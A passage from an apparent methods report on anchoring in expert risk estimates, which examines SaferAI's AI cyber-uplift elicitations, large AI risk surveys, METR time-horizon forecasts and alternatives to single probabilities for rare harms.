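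The remaining test examined whether experts stick too closely to their own recorded scores. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, recruited 108 researchers in computing-related fields to review an invented paper. Half saw an animated chart with a strong result. The others saw only its first frame, which showed a much weaker result. After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to have just discovered a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise their scores. The experimenter blamed a fault because reviewers might otherwise have kept their scores low to punish the paper's authors for a mistake.

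| Score | Before seeing the full chart | After revising | Saw the full chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of the reviewers who had seen the full chart from the start. For the evaluation score, which the chart affected most directly, the reviewers seem to have corrected themselves almost completely. The result for the overall score is less conclusive. Before the revision, a randomly chosen reviewer from the full-chart group had a 59% chance of giving a higher score than one from the frozen-chart group (with ties split evenly). Afterwards, the chance was 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 61%. This interval includes the original 59%, so the experiment can't rule out strong anchoring.

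Only 28% of the reviewers who first saw the frozen chart changed their overall score, but this was apparently enough to bring the two groups close together. So a team's evaluators aren't necessarily anchored just because most of them leave their first estimates alone. Reviewers who were not confident in their assessment did end up with lower scores than their counterparts (5.62 compared with 6.15), but each group had only 13 reviewers.

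These reviewers also had an easier task than most evaluators. They learned that part of the paper had been missing, and the complete chart clearly justified a higher score. An evaluator whose new estimate differs from an earlier one has to work out which is wrong, or whether both are.

### Passing the estimate on

People who form their own estimate can make it harder for the next person to think independently if they mention that estimate when asking for advice. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found that 20% to 50% of people, depending on the sample, included a figure of their own when they wrote to ask others for a number. The journal's newsletter, OBHDP (2024), gives the example of someone who asks how long a project will take and adds, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?"

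In five preregistered studies with 6,981 participants, people were more likely to share their own estimate with an adviser when they wanted to appear capable and hardworking, and less likely when they wanted to avoid influencing the adviser. Sharing an estimate did make a better impression, but it made averaging the two estimates less useful because they then had some of the same errors.

*What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports two preregistered studies with 2,109 participants. People who had engaged more deeply with a decision before asking for advice were more likely to pass on their own view. The paper suggests that people's own opinions come to mind more easily after they have worked on them. A rule that makes evaluators think first could therefore protect their own estimates while biasing those of their colleagues.

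Suppose an evaluator has written 30% and asks a colleague, "I got 30%, does that seem right?" The colleague would have said 10% if asked an open question, but gives the 30% a weight of 0.4 and answers 18%. The average of the two answers is then 24% instead of 20%. If both people's independent estimates have a typical error of 10 points, and the errors are unrelated, the typical error of the average rises only slightly, from 7.1 points to 7.6. But the gap between the two answers also shrinks, from 20 points to 12. Anyone who treats the colleague's answer as independent will think the evaluators agree more than they do, and may become too confident in the result.

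The team can prevent this by sending colleagues the question and the evidence without a figure, and collecting their answers separately. It should apply the same rule to casual requests for a second opinion, since an evaluator who has followed the formal procedure may still mention the figure in conversation.

### Recording a range first

In almost all these experiments, people committed to a single number, a rating or a diagnosis. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* examined how people revised the probabilities they gave to all possible answers, as well as their best estimates. In one of the five experiments on expected advice, with 200 people in the final analysis, participants gave a best estimate and the bounds of an 80% range before seeing another person's figure. But neither study compared people who first committed to a range with people who first committed to a point. No known experiment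 shows whether recording a three-point estimate before seeing other estimates leads to better revisions than recording a single one.

A range could help the evaluator decide how far to move toward the old estimate. Suppose the evaluator's best estimate is 30%, with an 80% range of 15–50%, and the old assessment's best estimate was 20%, with an 80% range of 10–30%. If beliefs roughly follow a bell curve, an 80% range is about 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviations are about 13.7 and 7.8 points. With independent errors and no drift, the old estimate gets a weight of about 0.75, and the revised estimate is 22.5%. This result is only as reliable as the ranges, but an evaluator who had recorded only 30% would have had no written measure of their own uncertainty to use in the calculation.

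A range could also give people an excuse not to revise. An evaluator who has written 15–50% may see that the earlier estimate of 20% falls inside the range, decide that the two assessments agree, and leave their best estimate at 30%.

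## How have estimates of AI risk been elicited and revised?

Researchers who collect estimates of AI risk already use parts of the remedy for anchoring. They usually ask experts to answer alone before seeing their peers' figures, and some also ask for ranges. But in two studies with detailed published records, experts read someone else's estimate of the same attack before giving their own.

Both studies come from SaferAI, a research organisation that builds numerical models of AI risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot from March 2025 in which cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a cybercrime group was to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. The researchers told them that the group would succeed 25% of the time without one. This figure is the baseline, the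 estimated value of a risk factor without help from AI. The change that a model makes to it is the uplift. Professional forecasters had estimated the 25% for another study.

The pilot used five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, to describe how capable the model was. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The experts worked in two separate groups and had to assume that a given task was the hardest the model could solve. They had 7.5 minutes to read about the task and enter a single figure, 5 minutes to look at one another's figures and discuss them, and 2.5 minutes to enter a revised figure. They did not give bounds for either figure.

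The first task was to analyse a malicious script, which the fastest team had done in seven minutes. The seven experts in the published data gave these answers:

| Expert (group) | 1 (A) | 2 (A) | 3 (A) | 4 (A) | 5 (B) | 6 (B) | 7 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 30% | 28% | 35% | 27% | 25% | 75% | 25.5% |
| Revised estimate | 28% | 29% | 28% | 28% | 25.5% | 30% | 25.5% |

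Six of the seven first estimates were within 10 points of the baseline, and all seven revised estimates were within 5 points. The average fell from 35.1% to 27.7%, mostly because Expert 6 lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%. The median was 28% both times.

This looks like anchoring, since it is hard to see how anyone would arrive at 25.5% without starting from 25% and adding a little. But starting from 25% was also the right method, because the question asked experts to accept that baseline and estimate what a fairly weak model would add to it. The correct answer may well have been "almost nothing" because, as Expert 4 wrote, an attacker with a 25% chance of success probably already had the skills that the task required.

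Every expert saw the 25% baseline, so nobody knows what they would have said without it. A better comparison group would see no baseline and would estimate the attackers' chances both with and without the model from the same evidence. Showing a group 40% instead wouldn't establish whether the baseline anchored the experts. That group's answers might be about 15 points higher, for an anchoring index close to 1, but people should give higher answers when they learn that the attackers are more capable to begin with.

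The figures are even harder to interpret because two experts misread the question. Murray and colleagues confirmed this after the workshop and left those experts' answers out of the analysis, but they don't say which two experts they were. If Expert 6 was one of them, the estimate may have dropped from 75% to 30% only because Expert 6 came to understand the question.

### Two groups, two answers

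The groups gave similar revised answers for the first task, but their answers diverged on later tasks. The table shows each group's average, using only the five experts with figures for every task (three in Group A and two in Group B).

| Fastest human time for the hardest task the model can solve | Group A, first | Group A, revised | Group B, first | Group B, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.7% | 28.0% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
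| 42 minutes | 44.0% | 41.7% | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% |

By the last task the groups' estimates were 34 points apart, about the same as the average uplift the five experts estimated for that task. Group A argued that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve complex problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. Group B's argument is a good reason to stay near 25%, but people anchored on 25% might also find it unusually convincing. Group A had read the same baseline and went above 70%, so anchoring didn't keep everyone near 25%.

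Only the first estimates for the first task came before any exchange of figures. By the last task, the experts had discussed four others. Expert 5 explained one of the first estimates for that last task by citing a suggestion from the earlier discussion to pay more attention to whether a task was "representative of a real network environment" and less to how hard it was. The two remaining experts in Group B gave identical revised figures for four of the five tasks. Across all the published answers, experts changed 19 of their 29 first estimates, and 17 of those changes were towards the average of the other first estimates in their group. The experts may well have been learning from one another, but their revised figures are no longer independent opinions.

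Some participants also said they felt inclined to raise their estimate for each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Their previous answers may therefore have acted as another anchor. Some increase was justified, since a model that can solve a harder task can usually solve the easier ones too. But estimates didn't always rise. Group A's average fell slightly between the second and third tasks, and Expert 1 described the third as more tedious than creative. The researchers could have estimated the effect of task order by giving different experts the tasks in different orders.

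Murray and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time raised the attackers' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. If anchoring on the baseline had kept the answers only 5 points too low, the real uplift would have been 10 to 15 points instead of 5 to 10. For models that could solve the benchmark's hardest tasks, the estimate was 40% to 65%, and disagreement between the groups created much more uncertainty than a few points of anchoring would.

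### Ranges around a number already given

SaferAI's next study did ask for ranges. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They assessed one risk model, of ransomware attacks on small companies, with ten factors such as the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. They answered the questions of four-step elicitation for each factor at five levels of AI capability. This would have required 200 numbers per round, but the researchers left out factors whose baseline was already at least 85%. The experts completed both rounds in their own time, with an online workshop in between. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting, led the discussion.

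The main text lists the best guess before the bounds. But Murray and colleagues list the questions in the IDEA protocol's order in an appendix to their methodology paper, so the experts apparently gave their bounds first.

According to the same appendix, each expert received the full risk model before answering anything, so they had already read a baseline for every factor, along with information about the benchmark tasks and other background. They saw their peers' figures only after the first round, so those figures could not influence their first answers. The baseline still could, and it could affect their bounds too, as another person's estimate did in Block and Harper's experiments.

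Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who disagreed with the group also expressed more uncertainty. For each expert, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. This correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if an expert's widest ranges always go with the largest disagreements, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts evidently gave wider ranges when they were further from the group, while others hardly did.

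The researchers avoid calling this calibration, because all nine experts could be far from the truth. An expert with better information than the others might also be right to give a narrow range far from the average. And if everyone stayed close to the same baseline, small disagreements would be weak evidence of accuracy. The units may have affected the result too. Ranges and disagreements are both thousands of times larger for damage in dollars than for probabilities. If the calculation combined both kinds of factor without adjusting for scale, it would produce a positive correlation even for an expert who ignored the group.

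One expert, asked to estimate the same factor with help from AI, gave an answer only a third of the baseline. Murray and colleagues suggest that the expert ignored the baseline, but the expert may have disagreed with it. Suppose the baseline is 60 attacks a year, and an expert thinks the true figure is 15 without AI and 20 with it. An answer of 20 looks like a mistake, yet it represents an uplift of one third. The questionnaire didn't ask experts for their own baseline, so the analyst can't tell carelessness from disagreement. Asking for it before showing the official one would solve this problem and give the expert an independent starting point.

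### Reviewing a finished estimate

The SaferAI team drafted each baseline model from incident reports, industry statistics and other data. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed the finished draft and suggested changes, which the team usually accepted. Murray and colleagues warn that this review risks anchoring, since a reviewer who starts from a finished model may stay closer to it than someone who builds one from scratch. They suggest having several experts build their own models and then work towards a consensus, but note that this would cost more.

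Murray and colleagues describe a small test of the review in their methodology paper. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in a draft, rewrote the reasoning to match, and sent the draft to one reviewer. The table gives each most likely value, with its range in brackets.

| Step in the attack | Team's estimate | Altered estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 85% (60–95%) | "probably a little high"; suggested 60% (40–80%) |
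| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 90% (50–98%) | Also a little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% (75–95%) | 25% (10–40%) | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle for the attacker |

The reviewer objected to all three altered figures, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk. His first answer is less reassuring, because the team had raised its own estimate by 35 points and he called the result only "a little high". He suggested 60%, which was closer to the original than to the altered figure. If he would have said 50% without seeing a draft, he gave the altered figure a weight of about 0.3, but he may have believed 60% all along. Either is possible, because there was only one reviewer and he gave no independent estimate.

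The test was also easier than an ordinary review, because the team had warned him that the draft might contain false values, and an evaluator reading last quarter's assessment gets no such warning. The alterations were large, from 20 to 65 points, so the test doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice an estimate that was 8 points too low. The paper also doesn't report how he responded to the nine unaltered figures. If he called most of those a little high too, his objections to the altered ones would be much weaker evidence that he could spot false values.

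### Language models as estimators

The nine experts assessed only one of SaferAI's nine risk models. For the other eight, the team used language models as evaluators, called model estimators. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, each a cybersecurity specialist with a different background, and collected an estimate from each.

The prompts that Murray and colleagues published with their methodology resemble three-point elicitation. The model first considers the minimum and maximum plausible success rates, then weighs the arguments, checks its answer and gives a final probability. The instructions for both bounds mention the baseline, and during the later check the model compares its estimate with the baseline as a ratio and as a difference. This comparison may catch absurd answers, but it could again pull the estimate toward the baseline.

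Murray and colleagues found that, on the ransomware model the human experts had assessed, the model estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. The model estimators matched the humans much less closely on quantities, such as the number of attackers, where their estimates were up to 70% lower. The two sets of estimates led to very different conclusions about total risk, and in some cases the humans predicted an increase more than ten times as large as the model estimators did.

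The agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it seems. The humans and the model estimators had the same baselines, so if both stayed close to them, their estimates would also have been close to each other. The same objection applies to a consistency test in the methodology paper, in which the team described the same AI system's abilities through two different benchmarks and got estimates within 3.6 percentage points of each other. An estimator that understood both benchmarks would give consistent answers, but so would one that added a few points to the baseline regardless of the benchmark.

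Murray and colleagues also tested whether estimates rose with task difficulty, responded sensibly to stronger attackers or better defences, and followed the same trends as human estimates. The model estimators did reasonably well, and their trend and reasoning closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. None of these tests compared prompts with and without a baseline, or with and without bounds, so they can't show how strongly the baseline anchored the estimators or whether asking for bounds reduced the anchoring.

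For some risk models, the estimators received a baseline range and gave a much narrower and more symmetrical one of their own. This can reduce the estimated risk even when the best estimate goes up. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline for damage per attack is most likely $1 million, but could be from $0.1 million to $10 million. The average is (0.1 + 4 + 10) / 6, or $2.35 million. A model estimator then judges that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, with a range of $0.8 million to $1.8 million. The average is now (0.8 + 4.8 + 1.8) / 6, or about $1.23 million. The estimator thinks that attacks will typically do more damage, but the calculated average falls by almost half.

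In two of the nine risk models, which covered espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk was lower with the AI systems of the time than without them. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to narrow ranges and partly to the estimators' reasoning that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. A team that revises an old three-point estimate should therefore compare the bounds as well as the best estimates, and ask for a reason whenever a range has become much narrower.

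Using five personas probably adds less independent judgement than using five people. The personas varied less than the human experts, which Murray and colleagues think could reflect real agreement or a lack of diversity. If each persona had a typical error of 10 points and the errors were independent, the average of five would have a typical error of 4.5 points. If the errors instead had a correlation of 0.8, because one language model produced all the personas, it would be 9.2 points. A second round, in which the estimators could take the combined estimates into account, didn't significantly improve the results, so the team used only one round.

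A team worried about anchoring can ask a language model for an estimate in a new session and leave last quarter's figure out of the prompt, whereas a person who wrote last quarter's assessment can't forget it on request. The team can then run the same prompt with the figure included to see how much the estimate changes. Leaving the figure out wouldn't remove figures the model had learned in training, so this method would work best for unpublished internal assessments.

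### Revising without asking again

With SaferAI's approach, a team can also update a risk estimate without asking anyone to revise a number. The experts' answers for tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve that links performance on a benchmark to risk. When a new AI model comes out, the team finds the hardest task the model can reliably solve and reads the new estimate from the curve.

Suppose a new model can solve tasks that take the fastest human team up to three hours. This falls between the third and fourth tasks in the pilot. A straight line between the revised estimates for those tasks gives a 48% chance of success according to Group A and 31% according to Group B. (Murray and colleagues fitted a smoother curve to both groups' answers.)

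Nobody has to look at last quarter's estimate during this update, so it can't act as an anchor. But if the baseline anchored the experts who made the curve, every later estimate will contain the same error, and two successive estimates could agree closely because they share it. The curve also depends on what attackers and defenders were like when the experts answered. Murray and colleagues point out that cybercrime changes constantly and that their models will need regular updates. Experts will then have to answer again, and the old curve could influence them. The same problem arises once AI models can solve every task on the benchmark, because the curve doesn't extend past that point.

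### What participants in larger surveys saw

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts assessed up to 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to weapons. Before the first round, they saw definitions of the risks and descriptions of five levels of harm. The published methods don't mention showing them any earlier estimates, so they seem to have started without anyone else's.

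According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the main question was how likely each level of harm was over the next five years if organisations and governments carried on as before. The experts answered by dividing 100 points between five levels, so they gave neither a best estimate nor bounds. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, as well as harms that are hard to count, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. On average, the experts gave catastrophic harm a probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

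The five levels could have pulled the answers towards an even split of 20 points each, much as the price bands may have done in the hotel experiment. Suppose somebody believes the chance of catastrophe is 2%, but gives a weight of one quarter to the even split. They would answer 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20%, or 6.5%. With ten levels, the same person would answer 4%. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the descriptions of the levels could move some risks above or below 10%, and they don't present the averages as calibrated frequencies. The possible pull towards an even split is another reason for caution, especially about their finding that all 24 risks had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with practical precautions.

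In later rounds, experts could revise their answers after seeing how others had answered and reading their anonymous reasons. To save effort, the survey also filled in each expert's earlier answers. The same arrangement led auditors in Bonner and Majors's experiment to miss changes in risk, although AI risk probably changed little in the month between rounds. The greater danger here is that experts would keep their old figures even after someone else's argument had persuaded them.

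It isn't entirely clear how often experts saw feedback on the severity of harm. The methods section describes feedback in both later rounds, but the supplement's list of contents places its example of severity feedback in Round 3 and its example of vulnerability feedback in Rounds 2 and 3. If experts saw severity feedback only once, they had one opportunity to revise those answers in light of other people's.

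The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 participants who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and discussing them. The organisers chose them because the two groups strongly disagreed, so everyone probably arrived with an opinion to defend. Asking such participants to write down a first estimate would record the starting point they already had rather than give them a new one.

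The Forecasting Research Institute also repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises a survey from May and June 2026. The summary does not state what background information panellists received, whether they saw earlier forecasts or in what order they answered, and it refers readers elsewhere for details of the questions. It reports more than single figures. For example, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. These dates work much like a lower bound, a best estimate and an upper bound, with the advantage that each has a stated probability.

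The two surveys are difficult to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives about 16% by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone, even though the threshold was a million deaths instead of 50.

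Differences between the questions explain some of this. Saeri and colleagues asked about total harm over five years instead of a single event, and included harms other than deaths and financial losses. They also reported averages, which a few high answers can raise. If nine people say 5% and one says 80%, the average is 12.5% but the median is 5%. The five-level format may also have contributed, but the surveys differ in too many other ways to separate its effect.

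For many of its questions, the institute asked for forecasts under both slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance under slow progress, and a 10% chance under rapid progress, that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. Someone who has just written 2% may choose the second figure by deciding how many times more likely such a catastrophe is under rapid progress. The ratio could then be sensible even if both figures are too high or too low. The pilot's experts were in a similar position when they moved from one task to the next.

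The cybercrime forecasts show why it matters what panellists saw before answering. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. At the same growth rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median expert predicted $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, so even the higher forecast implies slower growth. Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but if they read the 2025 figure just before answering, they may also have anchored on it and adjusted upward too little.

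## Which assumptions of forecasting research fail for AI capability and hazard?

Researchers ask people to estimate fixed quantities, such as the calories in a food or the height of Cologne Cathedral, because they can look up the answers. AI evaluators mostly estimate quantities that change, and many of their estimates are probabilities close to zero. Their reports can also change what happens next. Some of these differences weaken the case for three-point elicitation, some strengthen it, and some only change how a team should run it.

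### Capability moves while the estimate sits in the file

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel ran into this problem within three weeks. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panellists forecast how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI models would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a baseline of 1.5 hours and median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation nonprofit METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which meant that most of the growth the panel expected by December had already happened.

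It is easy to compare these forecasts with the wrong number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, then finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the same Mythos model's 50% horizon at about 17.4 hours, and using that figure instead of the 80% one would make the experts seem wrong by a factor of five. The model's 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.7. METR's data file had no 80% figures for newer models when Metavert read it in October, so the true frontier is probably well beyond 3.1 hours by now.

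The 1.5-hour baseline may have anchored the experts, but without a group that never saw it, we can't tell anchoring from a reasonable guess that turned out low. METR's data suggest that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). At that rate, 1.5 hours in April becomes 5.9 hours by the end of December, or 4.6 hours at the slow end of the interval. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every 216 days, which looks as if they started from 1.5 and adjusted too little. But they may have extended an older trend instead. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the rate between 2019 and 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, which is close to the rate their forecast implies. The 129-day figure also includes the Mythos result, which came too late for most of them to use.

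The baseline was also out of date in another way. METR later judged that AI companies' internal models had probably reached 3 to 4 hours at 80% success in February and March, which was the level the panel forecast for December.

Even a forecast that gives a range can stop reflecting the forecaster's beliefs within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best measured model had a horizon of about five hours at the time. Seven weeks later, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecasts already felt much too conservative, though they could still have turned out right.

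Before anybody compares estimates, a team can partly correct an outdated figure by moving it along the trend. With a doubling every 129 days, a three-month-old figure of 1.5 hours becomes about 2.4 hours, with a range of only 2.2 to 2.8 hours from uncertainty in the doubling time. After a year, the multiplier could be anywhere from 5 to 11, so the old figure is of little use.

The trend in AI time horizons may even be better known than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of progress isn't constant, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports acceleration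 on three of the four capability measures it examined.

This adjustment works for capability but not directly for risk. In SaferAI's pilot, when the length of the hardest task a model could solve rose from about two hours to about four, the estimated chance of a successful attack rose by 19 percentage points in one group and 3 in the other. A team can extrapolate task length but still has to ask people for new estimates of the risk.

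A forecast for a fixed date goes out of date more slowly than an estimate of the present, because a good forecaster has already allowed for the progress they expect. The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale up to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of the participants who answered both times stayed within a point of their earlier forecast. This stability could be due to anchoring, or the intervening months may have brought few surprises.

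Because AI capability changes over time, an old estimate of present capability deserves less weight, and anchoring on it does more harm. This strengthens the case for withholding the previous assessment from evaluators at first. When they do see it, they should also see the date of the old figure and a version adjusted for the trend.

### What a range around a probability means

An estimate that a meal has between 500 and 700 calories can be checked against the true number, but, as Hanea and colleagues noted, a range of 15% to 40% for the chance of one particular attack can't be checked this way. On a strict view, a probability already expresses everything the evaluator doesn't know, so if the evaluator would bet on the attack at 28%, a range adds nothing. The reply is that two people can both say 28% when one has watched fifty trials and the other is guessing, and a manager would like to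 know who is guessing.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that probability is the wrong tool for much of AI risk assessment. Lohn separates randomness from ignorance with the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Lohn uses the term Belief for how strongly the evidence supports a star on the next roll. It is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. If you have to give a probability, 1/3 is reasonable, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

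Suppose three evaluators know this much, and each has to give a lowest value, a highest value and a best estimate for the chance of a star. Alice takes the bounds to mean Belief and Plausibility, and writes 17%, 67% and 33%. Ben thinks about how often stars would come up in thousands of rolls. He gives each hidden side a one-in-three chance of having a star, ignores the 1-in-27 chance that all three do, and writes 17%, 50% and 33%. Carla thinks about a single roll and writes 33% three times. A facilitator would think Alice very unsure, Ben fairly unsure and Carla oddly certain, although they disagree only about what the question means.

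Lohn would keep the question about probability but add two more: how strong is the evidence that the harm will occur, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Whatever is left over is ignorance, and the three shares add up to 1. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability depends only on the first two:

probability = evidence for / (evidence for + evidence against)

Lohn uses this to reinterpret a disagreement in a study he cites, where a sceptical group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Both groups could hold that the evidence for catastrophe is worth 0.0005, if the sceptics put the evidence against it at 0.4995 and the concerned group at 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much anybody knows. Lohn doesn't think this is what happened, because the groups'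 stated arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, which a single probability from each group couldn't have shown.

The example also shows a weakness in the formula, which gives a 25% chance when somebody has almost no evidence (0.0005 for and 0.0015 against). A base rate for comparable events seems a better guide than the ratio of two tiny numbers.

Combining experts' answers is harder still. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, Lohn calculates a combined Belief of 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, one standard rule gives 4.2%, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming. He also accepts that analysts have had more practice with probabilities and may be less accurate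 with the alternatives, which he has not yet seen anyone try on AI risk. He argues that accuracy isn't the main aim and that the language suits the way people describe evidence. He quotes Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of these methods, in support of the second point.

The two extra questions may help an evaluator revise an old estimate more than the arithmetic does. An evaluator who has read "20%" and must then say what evidence counts against it gets a prompt similar to the one that reduced anchoring in Chapman and Johnson's experiments. Whether this also reduces anchoring in risk estimates is an open question.

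The advice to commit before exposure still holds, but the form should change. If asking about a frequency would be misleading, the form should say what the bounds mean. It could ask how low and how high the evaluator's own estimate might realistically go after another month of testing. If the next estimate falls outside that range, the range was too narrow. This check fails if the evaluator remembers the range and stays inside it.

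### Rare harms and the ends of the scale

A general-knowledge question can have an answer of 40% or 1,500 km, with plenty of room on either side. The chance of a serious AI-enabled attack may be close to zero, and there the usual way of standardising ranges breaks down. Suppose an evaluator gives a lowest value of 0.2%, a best estimate of 1% and a highest value of 5%, with 40% confidence in the range. (IDEA's forms would not accept a confidence below 50%, but an evaluator who is honest about a rare event might well want to give one.) Rescaling to 80% doubles the distance from the best estimate to each bound:

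new lower bound = 1% − 0.8% × 80/40 = −0.6%

new upper bound = 1% + 4% × 80/40 = 9%

The analyst can cut off the lower bound at zero, but then the range includes zero, which would mean the harm is impossible. Requiring at least 50% confidence doesn't help much, since the lower bound would still be −0.28%.

Log-odds avoid the problem. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

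log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

As p gets closer to zero, the log-odds fall without limit, so widening the range on this scale can't produce a negative probability. The evaluator's three answers become −6.21, −4.60 and −2.94. The bounds are now almost the same distance from the best estimate, 1.62 below and 1.65 above, which suggests that the evaluator was thinking in multiples, five times less likely or five times more. Doubling the distances gives −7.83 and −1.29, or 0.04% and 21.5% as probabilities.

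The last row of the table uses a bell curve on the log-odds scale, so going from 40% to 80% confidence multiplies the distances by 2.44 instead of 2.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own answers, at 40% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Proportional, in percentage points | −0.6% | 9% |
| Proportional, in log-odds | 0.04% | 21.5% |
| Bell curve, in log-odds | 0.02% | 36% |

Using log-odds removes the impossible value, but the upper bound still depends on an assumption the analyst made. The same three answers and the same stated confidence can give an upper bound of 9%, 21.5% or 36%. The evaluator gave a 60% chance that the truth lay outside 0.2–5%, but didn't say how far outside. If the harm would be very large, much of the expected loss could come from probabilities above 5%.

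So the team needs to ask about the tails separately. It could ask the evaluator for a figure that they are 90% sure the true frequency doesn't exceed, then ask what would have to be true for the frequency to be that high. If the evaluator answers "a working exploit that needs no human help", the team can look for one, whereas stretching the range by a formula wouldn't give it anything to look for.

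Capability tests have the same difficulty, because good evidence about the middle is little help in estimating the extremes. Metavert gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and GPT-5.2 one of about 5.9 hours, but their 80% horizons are almost the same, at 70 and 66 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which it says would need many more tasks, all very short, and could be distorted by a few broken ones. Even a perfect record on 300 independent tasks would only just show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than 1% of the time.

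The choice of scale also affects how much anchoring a team measures. Suppose an evaluator first writes 5%, reads an old estimate of 0.2% and moves halfway toward it. Halfway is 2.6% in percentage points but 1.0% in log-odds. A team that records a weight of advice for rare harms should choose the scale beforehand, because otherwise it could call the same revision small or large depending on the scale it picked.

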